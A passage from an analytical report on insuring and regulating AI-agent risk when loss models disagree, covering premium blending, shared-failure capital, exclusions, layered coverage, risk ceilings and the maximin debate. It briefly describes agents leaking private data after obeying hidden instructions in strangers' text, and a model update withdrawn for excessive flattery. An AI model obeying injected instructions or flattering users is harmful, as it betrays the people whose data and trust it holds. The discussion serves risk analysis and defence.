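|---|---|
| Most optimistic model alone | $8.8 billion |
| Frequency blending | about $9.5 billion |
| Severity blending | about $10.5 billion |
| Neutral insurer (a = 0.5) | $11.3 billion |
| Most averse insurer (a = 1) | $13.6 billion |
| Most pessimistic model alone | $16.3 billion |

The neutral premium consists of $3.8 billion of expected loss and a capital load of $7.5 billion, so customers pay three times the expected loss. Going from neutral to the greatest aversion raises the premium by about 20%. It stays well below $16.3 billion because even the most averse insurer averages the 15 models to get its expected loss. When the insurer had to survive a 1-in-500-year loss instead, the premium at the greatest aversion rose from 3.5 to 4.5 times the expected loss. The ambiguity load fell to 16%, however, because the models disagreed slightly less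 about the rarer event.

### Blending the models

Insurers commonly combine catastrophe models by frequency blending or severity blending. In frequency blending, the analyst picks a loss, say $50 billion, and averages the models' estimates of the probability of exceeding it. In severity blending, she picks a probability, say 1 in 200, and averages the models' estimates of the loss at that probability. The two methods usually give different answers.

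Severity blending and frequency blending can give very different capital requirements for the same fleet. For one fleet, the 1-in-200 loss is zero under the low model and $100 million under the other two, which have a combined credence of 0.4. Severity blending averages these losses, weighted by credence, and gives $40 million. But the fleet loses either nothing or $100 million, so this capital is either unnecessary or insufficient. Frequency blending gives the full $100 million.

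In Florida, both blends produced a premium below the neutral one, so Dietz and Niehörster conclude that an insurer using them may price as if it liked ambiguity. The premiums were lower partly because the blends gave less weight to the most pessimistic model, which predicted much larger losses than the rest. A neutral insurer gives that model half the total weight when setting capital, while each blend gave it one-fifteenth. After they removed that model, the neutral premium was $10.07 billion and severity blending gave $10.11 billion, but frequency blending still gave $9.3 billion. They attribute the remaining gap to the shape of the loss curves. Up to about the 250-year loss, the pessimistic models' losses climb faster than the others', and where that happens, frequency blending gives a smaller loss than severity blending.

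Whether this amounts to liking ambiguity depends on what counts as neutral. An insurer that considers 15 models equally likely has no obvious reason to give half the weight to one of them. A better test is whether disagreement raises the price above what the insurer would charge if the odds were agreed. We can make that comparison using the 100 fleets.

| How the insurer sets its capital | Failures it can pay for | Premium per firm |
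|---|---|---|
| Agreed probability of 1.36% | 5 | $1.86 million |
| Severity blending | 3.6 | $1.72 million |
| Frequency blending | 15 | $2.86 million |
| Dietz and Walker's rule, a of 0.5 or more | 18 | $3.16 million |

Frequency blending passes, but severity blending sets a lower premium for the disputed risk than for the agreed one. That is a serious fault, and an insurer of AI agents should avoid severity blending.

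The study's second case was much smaller, covering 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The models matched on the hurricanes but differed on how well the houses would withstand them. The neutral premium was $934,322, about five times the expected loss, and the greatest aversion added 43%. Both blends again gave premiums below the neutral one. Frequency blending reached the neutral premium only when the most pessimistic of the six models had more than 69% of the weight.

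That last figure is odd because, under the formula as printed, 50% would always be enough. At 50%, the blend would give the worst model the same weight as a neutral insurer does and give the rest to models no more optimistic than the best one. Elsewhere the paper describes the rule as averaging the highest and lowest losses, not the probabilities, and the results fit that description better. For the 100 fleets, averaging the losses would cut the neutral insurer's capital from 18 failures to 9.5. The published loads are therefore a rough guide at best, and an insurer adopting the rule should first decide which version to use.

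### Choosing the pessimism weight

Nobody has measured the pessimism weight that real insurers use. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer try several values, compare the resulting premiums and keep the value it can defend. They also tested what happens when the insurer cannot afford every model. Dropping a model from the middle of the range hardly changed the Florida premium, but dropping the most optimistic or most pessimistic one changed it more. Using only those two overestimated the expected loss. An insurer of AI agents should therefore have both extreme models and some of the others. If it suspects that the true losses could exceed those in its worst model, Dietz and Niehörster would let it add a rough multiplier.

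Competition limits how much an insurer can charge for caution. *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates insurers that each choose a pessimism weight and price with the same formula. When the insurers were of equal size, competition made premiums more stable and more customers got cover. When sizes differed, the small insurers took more aggressive positions on ambiguity to win business from the large ones. In a version modelled on Lloyd's of London, where one insurer sets the terms and others take shares of the same risk, insurers were more cautious and fewer went bankrupt. These results come only from a simulation, but several of the firms now selling AI cover are small and new, so regulators have a reason to check whether the insurers with the cheapest quotes hold enough capital.

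### When one cause hits every customer

The calculation above assumed that the 100 fleets fail independently under any given model. If they all run on one AI system and either all fail or none do, the insurer needs $10 billion of capital and the premium rises to $11.36 million per firm, the same as for a fleet insured alone. Disputed odds added $1 million per firm to the premium, and shared failures add another $8.5 million. For a large AI insurer, finding out which customers depend on the same system could therefore affect the price more than a better estimate of how often agents fail.

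Adding customers does not solve this problem. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the reason in a formula. Let q be the probability of a year with a shared failure. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shared-failure year − average loss in other years)².

If the chance of a shared-failure year, q, is 1.36%, and the insurer loses $100 million per customer in such a year and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation of its annual loss is about $11.6 million per customer, whether it has a thousand customers or a million.

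Trout and colleagues list several ways many AI losses could occur at once. A court ruling could expand liability for every firm that uses agents. One of the three cloud companies that provide about 60% of the computing could have an outage. A software supplier could introduce a fault into a popular tool, or an AI developer could release an update that makes its system worse. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within about a week because it had made the model too flattering. An attack could work on agents from every developer. Finally, agents from different companies could react to one another and cause losses, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people worldwide study this last danger full-time.

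They still consider accumulation risk low at present, or manageable through exclusions. Developers offer several AI systems that fail in different ways, most firms that build applications keep a backup from another developer, and researchers have found most of the known weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale. The first two points reduce the risk only if the backup works when thousands of firms switch to it on the same day. An insurer could require a test of this before giving a discount for having a backup.

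### Pricing methods proposed for agents

For the premium itself, Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), propose a product of factors:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident. The insurer can estimate it from similar incidents without AI, such as an employee's leak of customer data, and use red-teaming to estimate how bad the worst case could be. Because it lacks claims records, the insurer estimates the probability of an incident from tests of the agents under realistic conditions. Exposure is how much the firm uses its agents, ideally measured from the developer's usage data instead of guessed from the firm's revenue. The system factor adjusts for the agents' design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the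 kind of business they work in. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports.

The tests have an advantage over old claims because they measure the agents the firm runs now. But an insurer cannot derive the accumulation loading from them, and Trout and colleagues give no number for it. In the fleet example, the loading would have to be about 8.4 to turn an expected loss of $1.36 million into a premium of $11.36 million. It would also have to change with every new customer on the same AI system, so a fixed multiplier would not work. An insurer would do better to calculate the capital for its whole portfolio and divide the cost among its customers.

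Xu and colleagues would price each task from the agent's activity record, which lists the tools it used and the actions it took. They combine the record with the value of what the agent could damage and the terms of the policy, because a deletion that is harmless in a test environment may be ruinous in a bank. Their premium is the expected loss with a margin, plus a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, so it doesn't jump when the estimated probability of a loss crosses 1 in 200. If the fraction is 10% and the margin is zero, the fleet's premium is $4.08 million with ordinary averaging and $0.96 million with logarithmic pooling. The difference is fourfold instead of 35-fold, but neither premium ensures that the insurer has $100 million when it needs it.

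In a simulated portfolio, their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Charging every customer the same price had made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. The errors are measured against losses that the researchers calculated from the activity records using fixed rules, so it is not surprising that prices based on the same records came close. On real coding sessions, their risk score was only moderately good at telling dangerous sessions from safe ones (0.637, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1). The study is good evidence against charging everyone the same price, but it can't show that the prices would cover real claims.

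The method is probably more useful for preventing losses. On 1,000 real coding sessions, Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that sends an action for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. The rule reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, though Xu and colleagues also used rules to assign these losses. They also argue that an insurer can learn to price an agent only if it has a defined job and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent's past tasks may have little in common with its next one.

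### What a market price reveals

Insurers can also build ambiguity into the probabilities. *Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (Chen, Dhaene and colleagues, 2026) models competing insurers that price as if an adversary had shifted the odds against them, subject to a penalty that grows with the relative entropy between the shifted and original probabilities. The same method produces the exponential form of the smooth rule. The more the insurers fear that their model is wrong, the higher the price at any given level of industry capital. An insurer that also sets its capital by Dietz and Walker's rule should check that it is not charging twice for the same disagreement.

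Yet prices in this model can fall below the expected loss, even when insurers are cautious, if the industry has plenty of capital and its investments tend to do well in years with heavy claims. The investment gains then offset the claims, and competition lowers premiums. A low premium therefore does not prove that insurers think a risk is small. The model covers insurance in general, and its numbers are hard to take literally, since it implies a price cycle of about 70 years.

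For AI, insurers' investments would probably make matters worse. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. An AI catastrophe could reduce the value of the shares insurers hold just as the claims arrived. When investments fall as losses rise, the price in Chen and colleagues' model is always above the expected loss.

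### What insurers were selling in 2026

The most visible change in 2026 was the spread of exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to remove AI losses from corporate policies. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Insurers can choose not to use an approved exclusion, so these figures do not measure how many customers have lost cover. Some exclusions are broad, such as one from W. R. Berkley that applies to policies covering company directors, professional mistakes and fiduciary duties. The insurer filed a separate AI exclusion for general liability.

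Specialist insurers sell some of the AI cover that general insurers are removing. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own standard. Since 2018, Munich Re has backed AI developers' guarantees that their systems will perform as promised, and in June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. No single one of these specialist policies would cover the example fleet's whole $100 million loss. The largest AI companies have a similar problem with larger sums. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

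*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In the 461 combinations where the insurer's position was visible, the insurer claimed to cover the threat in 53%, was unclear in 28% and excluded it in 20%. The 53% is probably too high, because it comes mostly from marketing material and the policies themselves may cover less. Coverage also doesn't closely match recorded incidents. Seven products cover an AI system's gradual loss of accuracy, although a companion study of 3,054 public incidents found no case of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Firms may not report a gradual loss of accuracy, but it is also easier to insure, because a contract can define it and limit the payment.

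Limits are much easier to find than prices. Trout and colleagues call the specialist policies expensive but give no figures, and none of the specialist products in the survey has a published record of how its claims developed, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a premium pays for expected losses and how much for capital or ambiguity. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated AI cover. By comparison, disagreement between the models alone adds 54% in the example of 100 fleets.

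### When to cap, exclude, pool or refuse

A cap is suitable when the insurer can price ordinary losses but there is no natural limit on how large a loss can get. If the insurer covers only the first $50 million of a single fleet's loss, the premium falls by half to $5.68 million and the firm keeps the other $50 million of risk. This cap protects the insurer much less against shared failures, because 100 such policies could still cost it $5 billion at once, so it also needs a cap on its total payout for any one cause. With a total cap of $500 million, 100 firms using the same AI system would each pay a premium of about $0.57 million, but each would receive only $5 million after a shared failure.

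Such a cap works only if the contract defines what counts as one cause. After the attacks of 11 September, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues recommend settling the equivalent question for AI in the policy, for example by specifying whether errors from one faulty dataset count as a single loss.

Excluding a cause of loss makes sense when that cause could bankrupt the insurer and can be identified afterwards. Trout and colleagues think insurers should for now exclude failures of the underlying AI system but continue to cover mistakes in how a firm set up its agents. Without detailed logs, it may be impossible to tell the two apart, and the customer won't know what the policy covers until a court decides. An insurer that wants this exclusion should make adequate logging a condition of the policy.

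Sometimes the insurer should require a fix before setting a premium. An agent that can read private data, read strangers' text and send messages out is vulnerable to a simple kind of theft, because a stranger's text may contain hidden instructions to send the data out. Filters catch roughly 95% of known attacks, which is not enough when an attacker can keep trying. Removing any one of the three abilities stops this kind of theft, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that firms should do so before relying on insurance.

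Pooling helps when a loss is too large for one insurer but several can share it. If ten insurers each take a tenth of the $10 billion shared failure, each needs $1 billion of capital. The total is still $10 billion, so pooling does not make the risk any cheaper. Pool members can also share inspectors and claims data.

An insurer can reasonably refuse cover when it cannot inspect the agents, when the customer controls whether the loss happens, as with a company that lies to investors about its AI, or when the premium would exceed what the cover is worth to the customer. Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to refuse, because the insurer can charge for it.

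### Layers for an AI catastrophe

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to be able to cover, with difficulty, AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, they propose layers of coverage, in which each party pays only after the one below it has reached its limit. Suppose 1,000 firms have fleets like the one in the example, all running on the same AI system, so that a shared failure costs $100 billion. The division of that loss below is invented.

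| Who pays | Amount | Expected yearly cost at 1.36% | Under the low and high models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms, $5 million each | $5 billion | $68 million | $5 million to $500 million |
| Insurers and reinsurers | $15 billion | $204 million | $15 million to $1.5 billion |
| A mutual owned by AI developers | $10 billion | $136 million | $10 million to $1 billion |
| The government | $70 billion | $952 million | $70 million to $7 billion |

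The firms pay first, as owners do in the layered plan for earthquakes and storage tanks. Insurers could pass part of their layer to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a specified event occurs. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors must put up the full amount in advance. For AI, nobody has agreed on which event would trigger payment. An outage at a developer is easy to observe but might cause few losses, while a subtle defect could cause enormous losses without an outage.

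A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators have one, and Trout and colleagues credit it with helping the industry police itself, since every member pays for the others' carelessness. AI developers could likewise inspect one another and jointly fund safety research. But there are few of them and they may share blind spots, so a mutual would spread the cost of a catastrophe better than it would diversify the risk. They also compete fiercely, and inspections would require them to show rivals how their systems work or hire inspectors they all trust.

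Unlike private investors, the government doesn't have to set capital aside to back the top layer. At a 10% return, investors would want $7 billion a year on top of the expected loss of $952 million. A government that charged only the $952 million would cover its expected cost and make insurance far cheaper. Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear scheme, in which the industry shares the cost, to the terrorism programme. They call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy, and it may have weakened the incentive to prevent losses. They would also let the government require security measures in return for its backing and give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI systems.

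*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that a government scheme will come last, after firms have diversified their suppliers and insurers have tried pools and bonds, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one now and introduce it in stages. Preparing early seems wiser, because a government would find it harder to insist on a fee or on safeguards after a disaster, when cover is already disappearing. The government would still have to choose the fee, and the fair amount ranges from $70 million to $7 billion a year across the three models.

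## Setting limits on what AI agents may do

A premium or a fee determines who pays after something goes wrong. It works if money can repair the damage and somebody has the money. An overseer also needs limits on what agents may do when a loss would be irreversible, would be more than anyone has the capital to cover, or would fall on outsiders who had no say in the risk. A limit is a rule that forbids an action or allows it only with a safeguard.

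Prices also encourage too little care when a firm can cause losses larger than it can pay. Suppose the firm running the fleet is worth $20 million and uninsured, and everybody knows the high model is right. A failure would cost other people $100 million, but the firm can lose only its $20 million. Human approval costs $2 million a year and cuts the firm's own expected annual loss from $2 million to $0.2 million, a saving of only $1.8 million. The firm therefore declines a safeguard that would prevent $9 million of expected harm a year. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the firm's loss and the harm it causes, but only up to the policy's limit.

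### Sorting actions and setting ceilings

The overseer starts with actions instead of agents, because the same agent may both draft letters and delete databases. She sorts the actions by the worst loss they could cause and by whether anyone could undo it, then sets a tolerable yearly probability of such a loss for each class.

| Class of action | Example | Worst loss | Tolerable yearly probability |
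|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Placing an order that the firm can cancel | $50,000 | No ceiling, because the firm pays |
| Permanent, but the firm can pay | Sending money to a fraudster | $5 million | 1 in 20 |
| Permanent and beyond the firm's means | Publishing patients' medical records | $100 million | 1 in 200 |
| Fatal to outsiders | Changing the chemicals in a town's water | Many deaths | 1 in 1 million |

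Next she chooses a rule for estimating the probability. Suppose the fleet's $100 million failure would be a leak of medical records, so the ceiling is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The same three models then lead to three different decisions.

| Rule | Without human approval | With human approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.32% | 0.03% | Allow without approval |
| Averaging | 1.36% | 0.14% | Allow with approval |
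| Worst-case rule | 10% | 1% | Forbid unless another safeguard halves the risk again |

Below the ceiling, the overseer requires a further safeguard if the loss it avoids, calculated under her chosen rule, exceeds its cost. For example, a $50,000 review of the agents' permissions that would halve the remaining probability of a leak is worth $68,000 under the averaging rule, so she requires it.

The ceiling can require a safeguard that fails the cost test. Human approval costs $2 million and avoids only $1.22 million of averaged loss, but an overseer who averages still needs it to get below the 0.5% ceiling. By requiring approval, she in effect treats the leak as at least as bad as $163 million of small losses. Working out this figure is a good way to check a ceiling. If it seems too high to her, she should raise the ceiling.

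A ceiling on each firm's risk does not limit the total risk to society. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 200 chance of a leak each year, society should expect five leaks a year. If all the firms run on the same AI system and fail together, society instead faces a 1 in 200 annual chance of a $100 billion loss, which belongs in a stricter class. Someone therefore has to set a ceiling for the shared system, which no single firm can do.

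### How nuclear and aviation regulators chose their numbers

Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the limit works out at 1 in 2 million per year. Nobody can observe a probability that small, so the commission's staff use benchmarks for the reactor itself, which allow at most one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years.

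The commission compares its goals with mean estimates, which amounts to averaging. To guard against what the calculation may have missed, it relies on "defence in depth", which means several barriers that should fail independently. The operating record gives some reason for this caution. By 2011, five reactors worldwide had suffered severe core damage in roughly 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison with 1 in 10,000 is loose because those plants had different designs and regulators. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the barriers together.

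Aviation regulators derived their limits on system failures from accident rates. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these accidents were caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems, a rate of about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate by 100, so each such failure must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. They also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Less severe failures have looser limits of one in 10 million or one in 100,000 per flight hour, depending on their severity.

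How engineers classify a failure can matter more than the number they attach to it. Boeing did not class a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The agent fleet's safeguard depends on a similar assumption, that people approving actions will stop 90% of failures. If tired staff stop only half, the averaged probability with approval is 0.68%, above the ceiling.

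People who oversee AI can borrow the classes and the comparison with everyday risks more easily than the numbers. Even aviation regulators don't ask for the probability of a programming error, because nobody has a good way to calculate it. Instead, they require more rigorous development and testing for software whose failure would be worse. Other industries rely on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a safety case includes a probability, it must also include the reasons for believing that probability.

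### Risk tiers in Europe and at the developers

AI rules define many risk tiers but include almost no probabilities. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it must identify large-scale risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must also describe and justify its risk tiers, outline the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when its systems will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

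A recital of the code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess fully from the available data. Its practical effect is modest, since developers are asked to extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. This lengthens the list of risks but provides no method for deciding when models disagree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk, although setting it in advance stops them from relaxing it just before a release.

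OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code. It covers risks that an AI system will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. For cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, it has three tiers. The tiers describe what a system can do, not how likely harm is. OpenAI treats the results of a one-time test as a lower bound on a system's abilities. It has also treated a system as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out.

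In August 2026, OpenAI applied the worst-case rule to capabilities, with an unstated plausibility cutoff. A separate, older OpenAI framework defines a "Critical" capability as one that the company thinks could open unprecedented new paths to severe harm. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out such a capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. By 1 September, the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Waiting for that evidence would have delayed an overseer's response by more than three weeks.

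OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring AI systems during training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. Such figures for safeguards are rare. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. It had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest systems intended for release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any such training run at the frontier continues, but acknowledged that it will be hard to make the safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

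Anthropic has moved away from fixed margins. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a sixfold buffer in testing, which Anthropic dropped in 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure for the distance to keep from a dangerous threshold. That uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust the sixfold figure but a poor reason to have no margin. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, pairs each dangerous capability with a safety claim for which a developer should make a "strong argument". That argument could include a margin, although the policy leaves its size to judgement.

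Google also uses capability thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a system reaches them, which creates a margin of unstated size. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April 2026 version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same objection could be made to the phrases "strong argument" and "cannot rule out". For the fleet, one reasonable person might rule out the high model after eight failure-free years and another only after 31.

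### When a limit depends on competitors

Some of these limits loosen if a rival ignores them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a system with critical risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its recommendations for the whole industry on its own, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It promises to delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable system, or if every competitor with such a system has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It says it may pause in other cases too.

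The reasoning is sound for a single company but gives a bad result when every company follows it. Suppose two developers sell similar systems, and criminals would cause an expected $10 million of harm using whichever one lacks a safeguard. The safeguard costs each developer $2 million. If only one installs it, criminals use the other system, so the $2 million prevents no harm. If both install it, they spend $4 million in total and prevent $10 million of harm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced this approach, argues that honesty about the constraint is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies could use the approach as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

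Disagreement about the threshold makes cooperation even harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to invest jointly to avoid a catastrophe. Investment collapsed when players were unsure where the danger began, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

A government can impose the same limit on everyone, and two proposals from late 2026 would move toward this. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests before the most advanced systems are released, and for a debate about whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have American agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and have independent examiners check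 the safeguards. Neither proposal removes the need to choose a rule for handling conflicting risk models, because an examiner who assigns an AI system to a hazard level will also get different answers from different models.

### Whether to regulate for the worst case

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst outcome. Lawyers usually call this worst-case rule "maximin". Tokson thinks AI creates such a risk because, in a survey he cites, most experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparable. He defends the rule against writers who think governments should leave catastrophic AI risks alone because nobody can quantify them. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities.

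Tokson also argues that such estimates have some basis. Forecasters can look at how often AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, or how often a more capable species has driven out another, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. This seems to weaken his case for maximin, the worst-case rule, since someone with a probability could average over the outcomes instead. A defender can answer that experts' estimates supply only a range of probabilities, which is enough for maximin but not for averaging.

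*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) offers the most developed criticism. Sunstein accepts that regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities. He also rejects the standard complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint assumes the probabilities are known. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often place a probability within a range, such as 1% to 5%, and that may be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it. The fleet is a harder case because its 2.2% threshold lies well inside the range that the models span.

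When a range cannot settle a case, Sunstein starts from conditions that John Rawls set for maximin and Stephen Gardiner applied to precaution. The probabilities must be unreliable, at least one option must risk an outcome nobody could accept, and the chooser must care little about what she gives up by playing safe. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Few people with no idea of the odds would risk the bullet for another $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so even his version needs a rough plausibility cutoff.

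Sunstein objects that real precautions seldom cost so little. Eliminating the worst case in every pandemic might require people to stay home indefinitely. A society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on removing a few and have nothing left for lesser disasters that are 90% likely. Tokson can reply that he was defending a California bill with basic safety requirements, which he called a small step, and that such rules should be judged on their own cost. He also concedes that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harm it prevents.

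Lost benefits are a more serious problem for maximin itself. In one of Sunstein's examples, a technology could bring either net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and the probabilities are unknown. Maximin implies a ban, because a ban guarantees no loss, but a country that can easily absorb $10 million would be foolish to give up the chance of $2 billion. A defender of maximin would have to say that the rule is only for catastrophes, and that a $10 million loss isn't one. This is close to Sunstein's own view that regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they lose by avoiding it.

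His remaining objection is that a precaution can create uncertain risks of its own. Suppose some of the fleet's agents repair security holes, and waiting for human approval gives attackers an extra day to get in. The worst case with the safeguard might then be a break-in that the agents would have prevented. The overseer can still plan for the worst, but she has to estimate both dangers, and she may know even less about the one her safeguard creates.

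Sunstein and Tokson are closer than their labels suggest. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe are reasonable when its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. Tokson thinks AI already meets these conditions. They mainly disagree about how much of AI's benefit a given rule would sacrifice, which decision theory can't settle.

### Harms that nobody has foreseen

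*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) rejects risk management, the approach that both the European code and the developers take. Risk management presumes that regulators know the possible outcomes. But generative AI is adaptable and people use it in complicated settings, so it will cause some harms that nobody could have listed and that rules cannot prevent. Howell prefers rules for particular uses and ways to compensate people afterwards, and suggests that insurance is a more constructive approach.

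This criticism applies fully to the first step of the procedure for setting limits. An overseer who has never thought of an action's worst consequence will misclassify the action. But compensation fails in exactly the cases that call for a limit, and insurers need some of the same missing knowledge, since reinsurers tend to refuse the risk without it.

Some safeguards, such as keeping backups, restricting what an agent can access and being able to stop it, also limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted. Howell could reply that these measures have drawbacks too, and that broad restrictions may block useful applications to prevent harms that would never have happened. Her preference for rules about particular uses is sensible for reversible actions, where people can learn from mistakes without losing much.

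Mengesha suggests looking for policies that work in many possible futures instead of trying to agree on a forecast. The method, called robust decision making, tests each policy against hundreds of scenarios to find the conditions in which it fails. He also thinks developers' policies concentrate too much on prevention, since even prevention that is 99% reliable would eventually fail. He proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and governments would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. They could agree on a response even if they disagreed about how likely the emergency was. A register would not help with losses that are complete before anyone can respond, so limits are still necessary for those.

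### When the benefits are disputed too

So far, the fleet's safeguard has cost the same $2 million under every model. Suppose that human approval also slows the agents down, and that this delay loses $12 million in benefits a year if the low model is right. Under the other two models it loses nothing, because the work held up was not worth doing.

| Model | Loss without approval | Loss with approval, counting forgone benefits |
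|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.1 million | $14.01 million |
| Middle | $1 million | $2.1 million |
| High | $10 million | $3 million |

The worst case is now about $14 million with approval and $10 million without it, so the safeguard fails the worst-case rule, which would have justified paying up to $9 million for it. Approval fails that rule once the forgone benefits exceed about $8 million, and fails minimax regret once they exceed about $5.1 million.

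An overseer who plans for the worst could be less protective than one who averages across models. Suppose an overseer gives the low, middle and high models credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average loss is $6.3 million without approval and $3.8 million with it, so she would require approval if she averaged. Under the worst-case rule she would still reject it, because that rule gives no weight to the $12 million benefit, in which she has low credence.

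One extreme model can still determine the answer, but that model can now either favor or oppose requiring approval. Adding the model with a 50% chance of failure makes the rule require approval again, and then adding one in which approval forgoes $60 million of benefits makes the rule reject it. An overseer told to "be cautious" therefore doesn't know whether to require approval, because caution about failures and caution about lost benefits lead to opposite decisions.

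How the overseer accounts for the missing $12 million also matters. The table treats it as a loss, which seems natural if people already depend on the agents' work and would be worse off than they are today. If the service is new, she might instead count the $12 million as a gain that the fleet earns only if it can act without approval.

| Rule | $12 million counted as a loss | $12 million counted as a missed gain |
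|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Decline approval | Decline approval |
| Minimax regret | Decline approval | Decline approval |
| Smooth rule, theta 0.3 | Decline approval | Require approval |
| Worst-case rule | Decline approval | Require approval |

Averaging and regret depend only on the difference between the two options under each model, which the bookkeeping doesn't change. The worst-case rule, maximin, compares totals across models, so it matters whether the low model describes a world with $12 million more in it. Likewise, maximin bans Sunstein's $2 billion technology only because the ban counts as zero rather than as a $2 billion loss. An overseer can avoid this inconsistency by always comparing how well off people end up, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does. But she then needs to know how well off they would be under each model, which people may also dispute.

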